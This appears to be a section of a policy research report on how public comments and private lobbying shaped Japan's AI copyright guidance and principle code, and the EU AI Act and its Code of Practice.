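The guidance explains how existing copyright law applies to generative AI, including the exception that lets companies copy works for data analysis. It could clarify the limits of that exception but not change them. According to *Key Points of the Approach to AI and Copyright*, creators objected to companies training on their work without permission, to the use of pirated copies and to the prospect of infringing output on a large scale, while developers said it was unclear what they could use without permission.

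Creators got some useful clarifications. Further training meant to reproduce the creative expression in particular works falls outside the exception. A company that knowingly trains on pirated copies is more likely to be liable for infringement. If a model's output resembles an existing work, a court may infer that the output was based on it. But creators did not get a general right to refuse or to be paid, which would have required a change in the law.

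Technology companies had fewer complaints. JANE (2024) called the draft "extremely useful" for businesses because it built on the existing exception. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association's *Opinion on the Draft Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024) mainly asked for clarifications, such as a title specifying that the text was about generative AI. The final title is unchanged, but the opening sentence refers to generative AI.

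A comment posted by Meiji University, *Opinion on the Draft Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024), argued that courts should settle disputed points and that the guidance should stress that it was not an officially approved interpretation. The subcommittee's *Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024) opens by stating that it has no legal force and gives no definitive legal assessment of particular AI systems. This is close to what the comment requested, but most advisory bodies would include such a statement anyway.

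The same comment criticised the draft for going too far into hypothetical cases, such as treating technical barriers to training as a sign that a database might later be sold for training. The final guidance still excludes copying that would conflict with a database's future market. The best overall label is "kept", because companies could rely on the same exception before and after the consultation.

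### What the principle code asks for

The Cabinet Office's code on intellectual property was also voluntary from the start. The expert panel behind it discussed a voluntary guideline before there was any draft, according to the minutes of its tenth meeting (2025). The first draft, dated 12 December 2025, covered AI in general. Officials had limited the code to generative AI by the time public comment opened two weeks later, so the record of public comments begins after that change.

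Under Principle 1, companies publish an overview of the model's name, history, architecture and permitted uses, the types of data, and the names and purposes of crawlers. Companies also report whether they obey robots.txt, avoid piracy sites, keep training logs, try to prevent infringing output, and have a contact point for rights holders.

Suppose an illustrator finds AI images that resemble her work and is preparing to sue. Under Principle 2, she can give the developer the web address of her work and ask whether its crawlers covered that site. She has to explain why she is asking and promise not to use the answer for anything else. A user who asks a similar question under Principle 3 has to supply the AI-generated image and the prompt.

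The code's "comply or explain" approach relies on companies' own statements. The Cabinet Office does not review them or answer questions about them.

### What each side wanted

The consultation ran from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments, including some from 99 organisations. The Cabinet Office's *Main Opinions Received in the Public Comments* (2026) groups them by principle but does not name the commenters or include replies.

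Some commenters wanted to make the code compulsory and punish companies that broke it. Others wanted creators to be able to ask questions before they were ready for legal action, or wanted companies to disclose every web address in their training data. One commenter described artists who had closed their social media accounts to keep their work out of training data.

Many of the objections to the code matched those of BSA and CCIA, including the call to remove Principles 2 and 3. Commenters also asked officials to exempt systems for internal use, and some criticised the code as stricter than the EU's rules. The Japan Internet Providers Association's *Opinion* (2026) supported transparency in general but argued that a model's architecture was itself intellectual property. JANE's *Opinion on the Draft Principle Code* (2026) asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on and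 what would count as an adequate explanation.

The panel heard from several organisations in April, including newspapers, publishers, record companies and BSA. On 18 August it approved a revised text, leaving minor corrections to its chair. The government adopted the code a week later.

### What changed in the code

The table compares the draft that went to public comment with the revised text of 18 August.

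| Provision | December 2025 | August 2026 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Companies covered | Most that offer generative AI to the public | More exemptions, including for some contractors, corporate groups and industry tools | Narrowed |
| Information on training | Methods and parameter settings | Methods | Narrowed |
| Information on data | Training and testing data | Also data a system looks up to answer questions | Strengthened |
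| Watermarks, training logs and a published summary of the copyright policy | Included | Included | Kept |
| Who can ask under Principle 2 | People defending any legal right | People defending rights in creative content | Narrowed |
| Refusals under Principles 2 and 3 | Company explains | Evidence of technical impossibility is enough | Narrowed |
| Exception for open-source software | Yes | No | Strengthened |
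| Government incentives to disclose | Proposed | Not mentioned | Dropped |

Companies gained most from the wider exemptions. A business that builds a chatbot solely from a client's data, for that client's own use, is now clearly exempt. So is a company whose industry-specific tool almost never produces anything recognisable from existing works. A company that adapts someone else's general model for an industry and isn't exempt is responsible only for what it added. One comment in the official summary had asked for almost exactly that division of responsibility.

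Officials rejected some requests for exemptions. Three panel members questioned why a low-risk tool had to be specific to one industry to be exempt. Officials answered that a general exemption could let companies evade the code, according to the minutes of the panel's thirteenth meeting (2026). They also rejected requests to limit the code to developers of foundation models and to delete the items on watermarks and training logs.

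The revision changed the code's protection of trade secrets less than it appears to. The December draft already said that it would not force companies to disclose any of their information, including trade secrets. The revised version says that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to disclose trade secrets or sensitive security information, a statement that BSA's *Opinion on the Revised Principle Code* (2026) welcomed. Taken literally, the new wording protects less, although officials repeated it under all three principles to reassure companies.

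Rights holders gained from the removal of the open-source exception. In December, developers that struggled to make some disclosures because they used open-source software could give details of its licence instead. Some commenters feared that companies would use this as a loophole, while others thought it did too little to reduce companies' burden. Officials deleted the exception, saying both companies and rights holders had doubts about it. As with the dataset checks in the EU Code of Practice, both sides criticised a provision for different reasons, but this time its removal favoured rights holders.

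### How many comments made a difference?

By a rough count, the official summary contains about 160 separate points, and around 20 of them match a change in the August text at least partly. About three-quarters of the matching points favoured companies. The summary merges similar comments and doesn't show how many people made each point, so these figures can't be used to work out what share of comments succeeded.

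The evidence of influence is stronger for the code than for the other Japanese texts. Officials presented the August revisions to the panel as responses to the public comments and gave reasons for several of them. Takenaka, a panel member, linked the exemptions and trade secret protection to concerns two industry associations had raised in their comments. BSA, a trade association, also said the revision partly reflected its proposals, though it has an interest in showing its members results. Some ideas may have come from elsewhere, since officials said they based the exemptions for industry tools on needs they had learned about while consulting people.

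Officials gave the panel little or no explanation for some important edits. In their oral explanation, they described the changes to the list of disclosures as slight, but these removed parameter settings, an item that one commenter had warned might require companies to reveal too much detail. The changes also added the data that a system looks up to answer questions, which another commenter had requested.

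They also did not mention that they had dropped the proposed incentives. The December draft suggested that the government might use its own programmes to favour companies with good disclosures. A commenter objected that smaller firms would lose out because they could not afford to comply. Removing the incentives dealt with that problem but also took away one of the few reasons for a reluctant company to comply.

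Another unexplained edit helped users. Under the December draft, a user who made a request under Principle 3 had to promise not to use the answer in any legal proceedings. Under the August version, the user had to promise only not to use it to start a lawsuit, mediation or similar process. A user sued by an artist could therefore apparently use the answer in their defence.

The Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata ran the headline *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026) and criticised the lack of penalties. The December draft had no penalties either, so the consultation did not remove them. The revision made the code less demanding in several ways, but the code was already voluntary.

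### How companies have responded

Companies have been able to file their statements with the government since 26 October 2026. Five did so on the first day, including Google and the Japanese AI companies ABEJA and SB Intuitions, according to *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI Code* (Akinai, 2026). All three published information under Principle 1, but they differed on individual requests.

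SB Intuitions said it would tell rights holders and users whether a web address was in its training data or among the sources, as far as it considered reasonable given its records. ABEJA declined to answer such requests because it did not keep the addresses its training data came from. Google also declined. It said disclosure by web address did "not reflect current technical reality", because its models do not store the original data or addresses and it had no reliable way to check whether it had used a particular page. It added that answering could reveal trade secrets or security information.

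Google's first argument closely resembles an unattributed comment in the official summary. Officials did not delete Principles 2 and 3 in response, but in August they added a passage that allows companies to explain that a principle does not fit "technical reality". Google then gave much the same reason for not following the two principles. This sequence suggests that the comment helped make it easier for companies not to follow the principles, but it does not show that Google submitted the comment.

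The argument that the model stores no addresses is only a partial answer. Principle 2 concerns whether a site was among the sources of the training data, and a developer can check that in its crawling records. SB Intuitions' offer suggests that at least some developers can make such checks. Google may have a better case on trade secrets, or its records may be too large or incomplete to search reliably.

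The code does not let a company refuse requests simply because it has no system for answering them. The company is supposed to say when it will have one, and Google gave no date. Google could reply that it had shown disclosure to be technically impossible, which is an acceptable explanation under the August revision. Officials told the panel that cost alone would generally not be a sufficient reason, but the Cabinet Office doesn't review the filings, so it will not decide whether Google's reasons are adequate.

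## How much was decided outside the public record?

EU officials and lawmakers settled many details of the AI rules in closed negotiations, private meetings and workshops for model developers. Companies had far more access than campaigners did. Released and leaked papers contain at least one important request that appears in no known public comment. But companies failed to get much of what they privately asked for.

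Most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy. The group looks mainly for company documents, so its work reveals little about what publishers or charities asked for in private. It published the 2023 papers described below in full, so readers can check its quotations.

### Private lobbying on the AI Act

In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Schyns (2023) counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. The true total was higher, because most members did not have to report meetings and their assistants never did. One assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, who do much of the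 drafting.

The imbalance was greater at the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Lobbying of national governments is the hardest to see, because their diplomats in Brussels did not have to declare meetings. The group obtained company papers through freedom-of-information requests to Sweden, but other governments may hold papers that nobody has released.

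One of the Swedish papers was a 134-page table from Meta. Like the negotiators' own working document, it set out the Commission's, Parliament's and governments' versions side by side. Meta put its own wording, with reasons, in the column where negotiators would record the agreed text. Few charities would have the resources to produce anything similar.

Because the companies' requests were so specific, they are easy to compare with the law:

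| Private request in 2023 | Who made it | What the 2024 law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google and Microsoft | A summary of all training content |
| Limit the labelling of AI output to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft and Google | Labels for some text too |
| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Information on energy consumption |
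| Regulate only the most capable foundation models | Google and Microsoft | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, more for the most capable |
| Let companies exempt minor systems from the high-risk rules without notifying anyone | Microsoft | Registration of exempted systems |

Only the request on energy came close to succeeding fully, though the one on capable models succeeded in part. Corporate Europe Observatory said large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. A few weeks later, negotiators agreed on binding duties for all such models, though lighter ones than Parliament had wanted.

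The group also accuses Microsoft of having inside information. On 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for very capable models, Microsoft sent governments an "updated position" asking them to focus on such models. Microsoft may well have heard about the talks. But Google had made a similar request in early September, so the idea was already circulating and the date alone doesn't prove a leak.

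### One company's public and private arguments

Google's public and private statements from 2022 can be compared directly. In April, Marian Croak, a Google vice president, told a conference sponsored by the company that the "balance of responsibility" between developers, deployers and users needed to be clearer, and that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. In a private paper sent to the Commission in July, which Schyns obtained, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find it difficult or impossible to meet the rules on data, human oversight and transparency.

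Google wanted the same thing in both cases, but it named the duties it objected to only in the private paper. Officials could act on those objections without outsiders having a chance to answer them. A small firm that built products on Google's model might have replied that it couldn't meet the data rules either, since it had never seen the training data. Neither of Google's statements was part of a consultation, because the last public round on the Act was already over.

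A public letter can leave out how its signatures were gathered. In September 2022 the trade association BSA organised a joint letter against the rules on general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some small firms in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them not to, because exempting the developers would leave small firms with the work of compliance. One group that did sign, Allied for Startups, counted Google, Microsoft and Meta among its sponsors. It replied that it forms all its positions in consultation with its start-up members, and that the rules would also have covered many European start-ups.

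### Separate access to the Code's drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory produced *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) with LobbyControl, a German organisation that also campaigns on lobbying. The report is based on interviews with people who took part in drafting the Code of Practice and on confidential lobbying papers.

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the organisations never received the minutes officials had promised them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible, according to a participant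 from the rights group Article 19.

There is a reasonable case for meeting providers separately, since they would have to follow the Code and know most about how their models work. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require officials to include civil society. Google complained in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Those stakeholders did outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access. The Commission did not reply to the two groups' request for comment.

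The contractors who helped run the process also drew criticism. Wavestone, a consultancy, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Intellera, another consultancy, belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model developers. The think tank CEPS, which also analysed the comments on the Act's definition of AI, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Sources said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If so, the contractors could have affected which objections the drafters noticed, although nobody has presented an example of a distorted summary.

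Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The groups took their complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

The least visible period was between the third draft in March 2025 and the final text in July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz is a former Commission director, but this was an opinion piece and they published no documents to support the claim. If the claim is true, the companies saw changes in time to object, while other participants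 had to wait for the finished Code.

### What the leaked papers on the Code asked for

In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". The quoted passages add little to what Meta was saying publicly.

In papers sent to national governments, Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk instead of one that every company must assess. The drafters made that change in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated, though they might instead have copied a trade association's text. In either case, the two apparently separate requests had a common source.

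The group doesn't date the papers. But by its account, the optional category first appeared in the second draft and discrimination had moved there by the third, so the companies must have made the request between those two drafts. This is good evidence that they could have influenced the change. It also fills a gap in the published record, which doesn't identify anyone who asked for the change.

The released documents do not prove that the companies' request led the drafters to weaken the protection against discrimination. The papers making that request went to governments, whose representatives had their own workshops with the drafters, but no released document shows a government passing it on. The drafters also had their own reason for the change, which was that other laws dealt with discrimination better. They later restored some of the protection, which they would have been less likely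 to do if they were simply following the companies' wishes.

Google and Microsoft also objected to copyright checks on other people's datasets, arguing that these would "reverse the burden of proof". The drafters weakened the checks in the third draft and later removed them. The companies' request was less decisive here because every category of participant had criticised the provision.

### Pressure from governments

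Governments can also press for changes without submitting a public comment. In November 2023, during closed negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory said in a press release that major member states were acting "under pressure from Big Tech and their own industry".

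The group's own reporting also supports a different explanation. France hoped Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. A government could hold that view whether or not a lobbyist had suggested it. The three governments also lost on their main demand.

The US government intervened repeatedly. Schyns reports that in September 2022 the US government sent the Czech government, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, an informal paper warning that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome". The paper may have influenced the governments' decision at the end of that month to postpone the details, but not if it was sent in October, the date given in Wang's thesis. In August 2023 the US government suggested that experts checking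 foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent, which was close to Microsoft's request to remove references to independent experts.

Euronews reported that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code in April 2025. According to press coverage cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission called the Code too burdensome and wanted a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter came after the third draft, so it can't explain the cuts in that draft. Donald Trump's threat in February of tariffs over fines on American technology companies came early enough to have influenced them. Whatever effect this pressure had, it did not stop the drafters from firming up several copyright commitments in the final text.

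### Why lobbying expenditure doesn't measure influence

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports these figures from the two campaign groups' analysis of the EU's transparency register. Meta spent €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each. *From potato chips to silicon chips* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives a more recent figure from the same groups of €73 million a year for digital companies. This figure probably covers fewer organisations, so it does not mean that spending halved.

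Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million on US federal lobbying between January and March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

These totals cover lobbying on competition, online platforms, telecommunications and other subjects as well as AI. Higher spending also does not necessarily mean more influence, since companies may spend more because they are losing. Between 2021 and 2023, the industry's spending in Brussels rose by 16%, while lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models that most of the industry had opposed.

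Influence can also be cheap. Mistral had about 18 employees in late 2023, but a former French digital minister was arguing its case. Money reliably buys the capacity to take part, such as the staff to write a 134-page table or attend every workshop, but not influence. Similarly, the number of meetings shows how often officials listened to a company, not how often they agreed with it. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis which found that Google had held 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 election, more than any European company.

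### When a closed meeting replaces a consultation

The EU revised its sustainability laws without an open consultation. The revision, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 and lawmakers adopted a year later, reduced the number of companies that must report on their environmental and social effects or check their suppliers for abuses. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that a closed roundtable on 6 February 2025 replaced a public consultation. Businesses or their representatives made up at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the participant list, and only 13 were non-governmental organisations. The Commission published its proposal 20 days after the roundtable.

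The Commission did not publish the roundtable's agenda, minutes or participants' names. Its transparency rules exempt meetings that officials call to ask for facts or expertise. Transparency International EU obtained the list of participants 17 months after the roundtable. Part of that delay was its own, since it did not request the list until 10 February 2026, a year after the event (Artibani, 2026, *Omnibus 1*). The list arrived about five months after the law was adopted, too late for anyone to use it in the debate.

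The oil company ExxonMobil met the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, the day before the roundtable and later claimed that one of the two laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". This is unusually direct evidence, but companies have an incentive to exaggerate their success. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's procedure. *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* (Verstl, 2026) reports that the Commission disputes Transparency International EU's criticism.

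The 2026 amendment of the AI Act left a better public record because the Commission held an open call for evidence, but the Commission also relied partly on closed "reality check" meetings. Of 22 such meetings on various subjects, seven were for businesses only and eight had no civil society participants, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures cited in The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda*.

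### Before, after or without a public comment

Private papers rarely prove what caused a change, but they can let a researcher check whether it came after a public comment requesting it, before any such comment, or without one. A comment can have contributed only if it came first. If there was no such comment, the researcher has to look for other causes, such as private requests, legal advice or political pressure.

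| Change | Earlier public request | Earlier private request | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments postpone the details on general-purpose AI, September 2022 | BSA's joint letter | Google's July paper | Either or both may have contributed |
| Discrimination becomes an optional risk, March 2025 | None known | Google and Microsoft | The private requests may have contributed |
| Whistleblower protection becomes an example of good practice, July 2025 | None known | None known | The cause is unknown |

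The test works best where a government publishes every comment, as California did. If nobody in California's record asked for a change, the idea probably came from somewhere else. The Commission did not publish the written replies on the Code, so "none known" may only mean that a company asked for the change in its reply to the ordinary survey.
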